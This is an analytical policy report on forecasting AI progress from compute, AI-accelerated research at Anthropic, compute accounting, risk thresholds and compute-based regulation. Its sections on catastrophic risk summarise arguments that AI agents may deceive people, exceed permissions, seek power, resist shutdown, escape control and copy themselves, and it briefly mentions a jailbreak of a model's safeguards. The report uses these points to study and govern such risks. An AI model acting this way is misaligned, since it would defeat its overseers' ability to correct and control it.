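In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI's abilities. They measure ability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and employs Becker. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

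Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, written as efficiency A times training compute C:

Y = F(A × C).

The second describes how methods improve. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which take an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. The exponent β makes each proportional improvement harder to find than the last, so methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. After a while, the two effects balance when

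growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

The first equation implies that the horizon's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and C, multiplied by a factor γ, which measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's R&D compute. All the growth on the right-hand side then comes from one source:

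growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

Both the horizon and R&D compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If γ stays constant, horizon growth will remain proportional to compute growth.

Suppose a developer's R&D compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold. That halves the growth rate, because compute now takes two years to grow as much as it did in one. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon needs about 3.7 doublings to reach a working month of 160 hours, which would take 52 months instead of 26.

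The proportionality comes more from the equations than from the data. Quantities that grew steadily over the same years will look proportional to one another. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, for instance, so a model with researchers in place of compute could have fitted the same history. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out because they think compute may be the main constraint on research. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", meaning runaway progress in which AI systems improve AI methods without needing more chips.

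### A test on two model families

If γ is constant, then among models that share the same methods, horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this part of the theory directly on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in much the same way.

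They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points accounted for about 91% of the variation (R² = 0.906) once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

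The fit is good over about four powers of ten, but two model families are a small sample, and neither includes a model with large-scale reasoning training. The test also covers only the first equation. It compares models that use the same methods, so it can't show whether experiments or researchers produce better methods.

γ also seemed to shrink as compute grew. A curve that allowed for this fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With these diminishing returns, a slowdown in compute would delay AI's ability to complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years rather than two.

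### The forecast against later measurements

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025. These imply growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. On that path, models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, whereas simply extending the seven-month trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay relative to the trend is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

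METR's later measurements are well above both paths. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates for successive leading models: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These estimates imply that the doubling time fell from about six months to under four, and then to three. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

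If the theory were right and nothing else had changed, halving the doubling time would have required R&D compute to grow twice as fast, sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training, which raised scores a great deal with little compute, is the obvious candidate to explain the difference. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, though the fourth showed no acceleration and the exact rate could not be determined from the data.

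The projected delay for one-month tasks is much smaller under the newer measurements. Starting from 12-hour tasks in February 2026, models would reach tasks that take a working month in April 2028 even at the old seven-month doubling time. That is about when OpenAI's compute growth was expected to slow, so the slowdown would mostly affect longer tasks and higher reliability. Some of the apparent acceleration may arise because METR mainly tests software tasks, and developers concentrate their training on these. METR has also described abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

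### When AI does the research

The strongest evidence that forecasts should include research labour comes from Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

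The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the scores. Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case because, as METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

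Whitfill and colleagues had considered a version of their model in which researchers matter. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in finding better methods and experiments the other third:

growth of Y = γ × [(1 + 0.95 × 0.33) × growth of compute + 0.95 × 0.67 × growth of labour].

Leaving labour out of the forecast makes little difference only while labour grows slowly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. If AI raised the effective amount of research labour tenfold in a year, and compute still grew fourfold, the bracket would rise from about 2.1 to 3.3, and horizons would grow about one and a half times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about that large or larger, so a forecast that includes only compute may now underestimate horizon growth.

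Researchers are only one input to progress, so how much AI is speeding up their work is a separate question. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this by working backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

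Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. The gap between 3.5 and 10 shows how much these estimates depend on the assumed roles of compute and labour.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's attribution. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

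software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After adjusting for growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, since experiments can expand without the final training run growing. Anthropic's spending makes this plausible, since its compute bill reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and most of it went to research and development. But nobody outside the company knows how that spending is split between experiments, training and running AI agents, and Tadepalli's result depends on the split.

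If the acceleration needs a large increase in R&D compute, a government could slow it by limiting that compute, as Tadepalli recommends. If AI labour can substitute for experiments, the limit would have less effect unless it also covered the compute that runs the AI researchers.

### Why R&D compute is worth tracking

AI systems that do research run on chips, so the growth of AI labour should be visible in a developer's accounts. Suppose a developer sets aside 100,000 H100-equivalents to run a model as a research assistant. The other figures here are invented but plausible. Generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently, so utilisation might be only 10%, which gives 10^19 operations per second. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token needs about 10^12 operations to generate each one, so the chips produce 10 million tokens a second. If one copy of the model works at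 50 tokens a second, the developer can run 200,000 copies at once.

That number measures the quantity of AI labour available to the developer, but not its quality. Two hundred thousand copies that need constant correction might add less than a few hundred excellent engineers. Better models also do more with each token, so the share of compute used to run AI researchers could stay flat while their contribution rose. Still, a developer that moves a tenth of its chips from customers or experiments to internal agents shows how valuable it thinks those agents are, which total training compute would not reveal.

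Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the growing use of AI in its own development, "given enough compute", points towards a system that could develop its successor unaided. Developers' figures on these measures need outside checking, because a developer may gain from looking either advanced or safe.

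*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such accounts. The company would log every job on its chips with the type and number of chip-hours, the responsible user, and the model or data involved. When an AI agent launches an experiment, the log would link the agent to the job, so an auditor could see how much research compute AI systems were directing. The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check them.

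Sorting the jobs is the difficult part. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves a model's abilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, because a company could otherwise relabel its most sensitive work. To catch mislabelling, they suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those the company classed as not affecting capabilities. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when a company is trying to cheat.

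Their category of internal inference would need to be split before it could serve as an indicator of automated research. It includes coding agents, but also evaluations and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Because practice attempts are part of training, only a rise in coding agents would mean more AI labour and bear directly on whether Whitfill and colleagues were right to leave labour out.

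### Compute, benchmarks and expert judgement

The choice of method changes the forecast date of a milestone by years. The table compares forecasts of when models will complete one-month software tasks with 50% reliability.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 compute projection (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2033 |
| Seven-month doubling, fitted to data up to 2025 | 2029 |
| Seven-month doubling from 12 hours in February 2026 | April 2028 |
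| 3.5-month doubling from 12 hours in February 2026 | March 2027 |

Benchmark trends reflect new developments fastest, as they did after reasoning models arrived, but they don't show why the trend changed, so they can't be used to predict when the change will end. *METR Time Horizons* lists a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as one plausible outcome. Public scores also lag because the strongest models are often internal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still see one jump followed by a return to the old pace. The estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR could include the newest internal models.

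Compute forecasts respond more slowly, but they can be used to answer conditional questions. A minister deciding whether to approve power lines or restrict chip sales needs to know how the outlook would change with more or less compute, which a benchmark trend cannot show. Whitfill and colleagues built a web tool that converts any future path of compute into a path for time horizons. Its results are only as reliable as the assumption about labour, so a government using it should run at least one version in which AI multiplies research labour.

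Experts can consider evidence that no model includes, but their forecasting record is poor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, a policy research organisation. In the latest large survey it cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same kind of survey a year before. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Prediction markets and models based on compute gave central dates in the 2030s for comparable milestones. Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

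Specialists have done little better over short periods. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI's effect on AI research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year in which METR found a speed-up of about 2 times. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely, and that the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known to show whose judgement to trust.

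These methods fail in different ways, so there is reason to run them side by side. The timing of a disagreement between them can be informative. Horizons began doubling in under four months while OpenAI's compute grew at its usual rate, so a government tracking both would have known in 2025 that something other than scale was driving progress.

### A government dashboard

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual reviews would be too slow if major advances come in the late 2020s. They recommend following several imperfect indicators as close to real time as possible, and they suggest time horizons, private benchmarks and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. Adding compute gives a dashboard along these lines:

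| Indicator | Source | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and data centres under construction | Chipmakers, permits, satellite images | More or less compute in one to two years |
| R&D compute of each leading developer | Audited company reports | Faster or slower progress within months |
| Compute spent running AI on research | Audited job logs | Growth in AI research labour |
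| Time horizons and private test scores, including internal models | Independent evaluators | A change in the pace of progress itself |
| Staff estimates of AI's contribution | Confidential surveys and interviews | Automation that the other figures miss |

A government can already fill in much of the first row from public estimates, which give rough totals of each developer's compute but not how it is divided between research and service. Filling in the third and fifth rows requires the developer's cooperation or a legal duty to report. The fourth needs test questions that developers have never seen, and Sarma and colleagues want organisations independent of the developers to write and keep them.

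The figures would be of little use without agreement on when to act, so the review proposes setting triggers in advance. Examples are AI completing several-week software projects without help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would mean that plans that assume slow progress need revision. The first may happen very soon. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to two working weeks by about the end of November. For the second, Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

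Developers are badly placed to judge alone whether they have passed such a trigger. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the main threshold too. A regulator with quarterly figures for R&D compute and how it was divided among uses could not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, but it would have had grounds to ask in the summer, before METR finished its review.

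## From capability to catastrophic risk

Two systems with the same abilities can pose very different risks. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it tried to make it safer by offering different configurations for general users and for higher-risk work, rather than by making it less capable. Fable's safeguards were meant to stop people from using it to search for security flaws, but Amazon found a way around them, known as a jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that this discovery apparently prompted a US government restriction, and that Anthropic then suspended Fable for everyone because it could not tell citizens from non-citizens. Access resumed on 30 June with a new system for blocking jailbreaks. The government's view of the risk had changed twice within weeks, and Fable's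 training compute would not have explained either change.

### What a risk estimate needs

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, in the definition used by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. To estimate it, analysts need a threat model, which is a description of the steps that lead from a cause, such as a model's knowledge of toxins, to a harm, such as deaths. For deliberate misuse, a simple threat model is

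extra harm per year = attackers × share who get help × increase in each one's chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year would like to carry out a mass poisoning and that safeguards let 5% of them get useful help from a model. The help raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The extra harm is

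1,000 × 0.05 × 0.0009 × 10,000 = 450 deaths a year.

That average is equivalent to about one additional attack every 22 years. If the safeguards stopped working, all 1,000 people could get help, and the average would rise to 9,000 deaths a year even though the model's abilities had not changed.

Capability tests help estimate only the third factor, and they do so incompletely because they seldom cover obtaining materials or avoiding the police. Police and intelligence services know more than AI evaluators do about how many people want to carry out an attack and how competent they are. The second factor depends on the model's safeguards and on how the developer releases it. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

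The chance of success also depends on society's defences, which AI can strengthen. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have since started projects that use such models to protect important software. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement. Publishing a flaw lets users fix it but also shows attackers where to look, so the count doesn't show whether defenders or attackers gained more.

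Epoch AI's *Data Insights* offers two better clues. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is reassuring about everyday cybercrime, but the polls are almost no help in estimating the chance of a rare attack on, for example, a power grid. In October, the best model that anyone could download was about as capable at cyber tasks as the leading closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Defenders therefore have roughly half a year to prepare before attackers can run a comparable model without a company monitoring them.

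An AI system could cause a catastrophe without an attacker if it pursued goals that nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes two ways a system could come to have such goals. Developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or the system may behave well in training and tests but follow another goal once in use. Estimating this risk requires knowing how often the system deceives people, exceeds its permissions or resists being shut down, and how often its overseers would fail to notice.

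Severity can dominate the result. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that AI kills all eight billion people means an average of 80,000 deaths a year, far more than in the poisoning example. A chance of 1 in 10 million means an average of 800. With no past cases to count, nobody can determine which probability is closer to the truth, yet the two would justify very different policies.

### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

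Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures and what a government or company should use it for.

| Threshold | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training took more than 10^25 FLOP | First filter for closer scrutiny and some precautions |
| Capability | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Main trigger for additional safeguards |
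| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of a given harm by more than a set amount | Basis for setting capability thresholds, and one consideration in decisions |

Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI developers lack the long records of component failures that engineers in these industries partly rely on to estimate such probabilities.

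Koessler and colleagues call compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" because it is even further removed from risk than capability is. They conclude that a compute threshold should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

They recommend working backwards from an acceptable level of risk to a capability threshold. In the poisoning example, suppose a government would tolerate one additional attack per 1,000 years. Fifty people a year get help, so the model may raise each one's chance of success by at most

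0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

Experts would then have to judge which test results correspond to that much help. If the developer released the model for download, all 1,000 people could get help and the limit would fall to 1 in a million. A capability threshold that is strict enough for a well-guarded model can therefore be much too lax for an open one.

The expert judgement is the weak point. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and that a company facing a limit has an incentive to produce low ones. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Ignoring likelihood, however, can lead to needlessly strict limits. They observed in 2024 that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely it was to do so.

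### How weak links compound

Suppose that training compute has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.7 with danger. Both numbers are invented. If compute affects danger only through capability, the correlation between compute and danger is

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other explains. With a correlation of 0.56, compute would explain only about 31% of the variation in danger between models.

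A correlation of 0.56 is still useful for some purposes. If both quantities follow bell curves, then for two models picked at random, the one with more compute would be the more dangerous about 70% of the time. Compute would work less well as a filter. A regulator that examined the 10% of models with the most compute would find only about 36% of the most dangerous 10%. To find 70% of them, it would have to examine nearly a third of all models.

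The multiplication is valid only if compute has no other effect on danger, which is doubtful. A developer with a lot of compute can run more copies of its model, which would strengthen the correlation, but it may also spend more on safeguards than a small developer, which would weaken it. The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. Compute should predict danger fairly well across all models, from small phone models to the largest systems, because it varies enormously among them, but it would predict very little among a handful of leading models with similar training compute.

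No one has measured the second correlation, because there is no accepted scale of danger on which to place models.

### The case that danger grows with compute

Bengio and colleagues argue that more compute raises the likelihood and severity of losing control of AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach goals. An agent can escape human control only if it is good enough at skills such as hacking and deception, and more compute makes an agent more likely to have those skills. An agent that has escaped can do more damage if it can also design biological weapons or operate robots.

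More compute may also make flawed instructions more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues compare the difficulty of writing instructions for an AI system to that of writing laws without loopholes. A system with little planning ability may never find the gap between its instructions as written and what their author meant, but one that can search through many more plans is more likely to find it. Such a system is also more likely to find plans that involve gaining power or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal.

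Most of this is reasoning about future systems. For evidence from existing ones, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt, Denison and others as showing that they become more prone to misalignment and deception when trained with more compute. Bengio and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that sufficiently advanced agents are likely to become misaligned.

Bengio et al. want developers to build a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would not pursue goals. They expect it to become safer with more compute, because its training would have a single best solution and more compute would bring the system closer to it. If they are right, whether more compute makes AI more dangerous depends on the kind of system developers train with it. A regulator would then need to know whether a large training run was producing a system that pursues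 goals.

The strongest part of the argument is that some catastrophes require abilities that weak systems lack. This makes it reasonable to watch the largest training runs most closely. But we can't tell from this how much compute is dangerous, or whether doubling it would raise the risk by 1% or tenfold.

### Measurements across models

There is little direct evidence that catastrophic risk rises with training compute. Hooker (2024), who is otherwise sceptical that compute tracks risk, cites studies in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* finding that larger models tend to produce more toxic text. They also memorise more rare details from their training data, which makes them more likely to leak private information. But both effects already appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and neither is a catastrophic harm.

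Measurements of more dangerous abilities usually compare models by date. Epoch AI combined several cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Dangerous ability is clearly rising, but training compute, training methods and the tools around the models all changed over the same period, so the index can't show how much of the rise is due to compute. An early internal version of Mythos Preview scored much lower than the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, so evaluators can get quite different results for versions with the same name.

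Heim and Koessler note that more capable models can also be more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces the risk of failures, but that wider use and greater abilities increase the possible damage. They wrote in 2024 that it was impossible to say which effect was larger because the data did not exist.

A better study would take one family of models, trained the same way at several sizes, and test each size for dangerous skills and misbehaviour. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families to relate compute to the length of tasks that models can complete. The same design could test whether larger models deceive their users more often, as long as every size received the same safety training. It would still miss dangers that appear only in models larger than those tested.

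### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, calls the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Much of the critique concerns the link between compute and capability. Hooker points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. That comparison overstates the case, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Falcon used about five times as much compute. The smaller model still performed better with much less compute, but differences in efficiency between developers can be well over fivefold.

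Hooker's objections about risk itself are harder to answer. If two developers use the same amount of compute but only one gives its model safety training, that model will be much less dangerous. Risk also comes from whole systems. A company can connect several modest models to each other and to tools such as search engines, and the resulting system can do things that none of the models could do alone. A user can also give a model a long document, perhaps one containing sensitive biological data, and so supply knowledge that its training lacked.

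In Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Hooker contrasts compute thresholds with ones that work well in other fields. Doctors give special care to babies below a certain birth weight, and airports limit how close obstacles may be to flight paths. In both cases, good evidence links the measurement directly to the harm. Hooker finds no comparable evidence for thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and doubts that researchers can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats much of the critique and describes better algorithms as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based oversight.

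Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what compute thresholds are for. They propose using compute only as a first filter, so a regulator can later lift precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about registration rules: if the filter selects a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork.

Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They expected such gains to leave the ranking of models largely intact, because some techniques help larger models more and none was likely to let a model skip several generations. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Reasoning models arrived soon afterwards, with gains near the top of that range. If training compute grows fourfold a year,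 a 20-fold gain equals about two years of progress, so regulators would not find a change of this size very gradual.

Hooker's examples show that a regulator can't judge how dangerous a model is from its training compute, and that nobody derived the existing limits from an estimate of risk. Compute could still be useful as a filter, because any imperfect correlation has exceptions, and a list of them doesn't show how common they are.

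Heim and Koessler answer the problem of false alarms well, since a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a closer look. Their answer to the problem of missed models is weaker. In the invented example above, a filter that selected the top tenth of models by compute would miss nearly two-thirds of the most dangerous tenth, and later tests would not catch them because the regulator tests only the models that the filter selects. Whether that matters depends on the harm. A filter set at high compute is well suited to the danger that Bengio and colleagues describe, which requires very capable general agents, but badly suited to specialised tools.

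### ESM3, a specialised biology model

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and it fills in the rest. Its legitimate uses include designing vaccines and treatments. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) considers whether such a tool could also help someone make a biological weapon.

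They use a seven-step chain that begins with the intention to attack and ends with the release of a biological agent. An attacker has to succeed at every step. In their judgement, ESM3 could make four of the seven easier. Small improvements at several steps can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance at each step. The chance of completing all seven is

0.2^7 ≈ 0.000013, or about 1 in 78,000.

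If a tool raised four of the steps to 30%, the chance would become

0.3^4 × 0.2^3 ≈ 0.000065, or about 1 in 15,000.

The tool therefore increases the risk fivefold, even though every step is still more likely to fail than to succeed. But if the attacker cannot get laboratory access, the risk stays at zero however good the tool is.

Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, and ran no experiments. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. The case for treating ESM3 as dangerous is therefore plausible but unproven, so a regulator would want to examine the model more closely.

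A filter designed for general-purpose models would probably not provide one. ESM3's reported training compute is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Qureshi and colleagues assign this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. That looks like a mistake. They give the training data as 771 billion tokens, for which the usual formula yields only

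6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is close to the reported figure if training went through the data more than once. So the figure of 10^24 almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which users can reach only through the company's service, with safety filters. The free version has no such filters and probably took less than a hundredth as much compute. If so, the correction strengthens the argument, because the version an attacker could most easily obtain is also the one least likely to be flagged by counting compute.

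Lowering the general threshold far enough to include the free version would also bring in many harmless language models. The obvious alternative is a separate threshold for biology. The 2023 US order, since revoked, set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that xTrimoPGLM exceeded this threshold sixfold without being clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

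Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure about compute thresholds in biology. Highly specialised tools need so little compute that a threshold covering them could apply to a very large number of laboratories, and data quality matters more to what these tools can do. Researchers also know much less about how the tools' abilities scale. A regulator would learn more about a model like ESM3 from details of its training data, its functions and who can download it than from any count of operations.

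### How many copies can run

Training compute affects what one copy of a model can do. The chips available after training limit how many copies can work at once, both worldwide and within a single developer.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of these chips, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran a model like Kimi K2.6 with inputs of 128,000 tokens per request, they could produce about 500 million tokens a second, enough for about 14 million simultaneous sessions at 35 tokens a second each. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, they could support about 570 million sessions. Long inputs reduce the number so much because the chips have to store and repeatedly reread them. AI agents usually need long inputs to keep track of files, instructions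 and earlier steps, so the lower figure is the better guide to how many agents the chips could run.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A government that tracked only H100-equivalents would have missed this part of the growth. If agent capacity kept growing at 4.6-fold a year, 14 million sessions would become about 66 million in a year.

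The number of copies matters most for harms that depend on repeated attempts, such as searching software for flaws or deceiving people by email. If each of n attempts has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an invented p of one in a million, 100,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. If the number of attempts grows 4.6-fold, the chance rises to 37%. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so their attempts are not fully independent. If one copy cannot find a flaw, the others may miss it too, and the additional attempts then raise the chance by less than calculated. Additional copies also help less when the obstacle is physical, because an attacker with one laboratory can run only so many experiments, however many agents suggest them.

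The need for chips also limits misuse. Most of the world's capacity belongs to companies that can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Someone who stole a model, or a system that had escaped control, would have to rent, steal or hack into computers to run it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI could copy itself as far as its computing resources allowed. Even 1% of the Blackwell capacity would support about 140,000 long-input sessions, so a thief or an escaped system could operate on a large scale with a small share of the world's chips.

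An operator can also use the same chips to run fewer copies of a model, with each copy using more tokens per task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this could make a model trained below a compute threshold as powerful as models above it. However, performance levels off unless researchers find ways to make use of the extra tokens, and an older model might gain little from 100,000 times as many. Even where extra tokens help, the chips can complete only a tenth as many tasks if each task takes ten times as many tokens. Inference capacity therefore limits the combination of quality and quantity, but outsiders cannot see which of the two an operator has chosen.

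Governments could use power data to estimate roughly how many AI agents a data centre could run. Artificial Analysis has developed a test that replays real coding work on a computer system and measures how many agents the system can support per megawatt at acceptable speeds. A regulator could multiply the result for a given type of chip by the data centre's power capacity, which satellite images and permits already reveal. The estimate would be approximate because larger models need more computing power per token, and an attacker willing to wait for slow responses could run more agents than the test's speed targets allow.

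## Deciding which models to examine

Examining an AI model thoroughly takes specialists, time and the developer's cooperation, so a regulator has to choose which models to examine before it knows which ones are dangerous. Several laws use a compute threshold to make the initial selection. When a developer calculates that a planned model will exceed the threshold, it notifies the regulator. The developer then tests the model and assesses the risk, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs.

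### Five design questions

Heim and Koessler break the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks it should counter, which models could pose them, what a regulator can measure to pick out those models, at what value the rule should begin to apply, and what developers whose models exceed that value must do.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, addresses all five questions. It defines the risks as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. The bill covers general-purpose models and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The duties range from publishing a report to hiring a licensed inspector.

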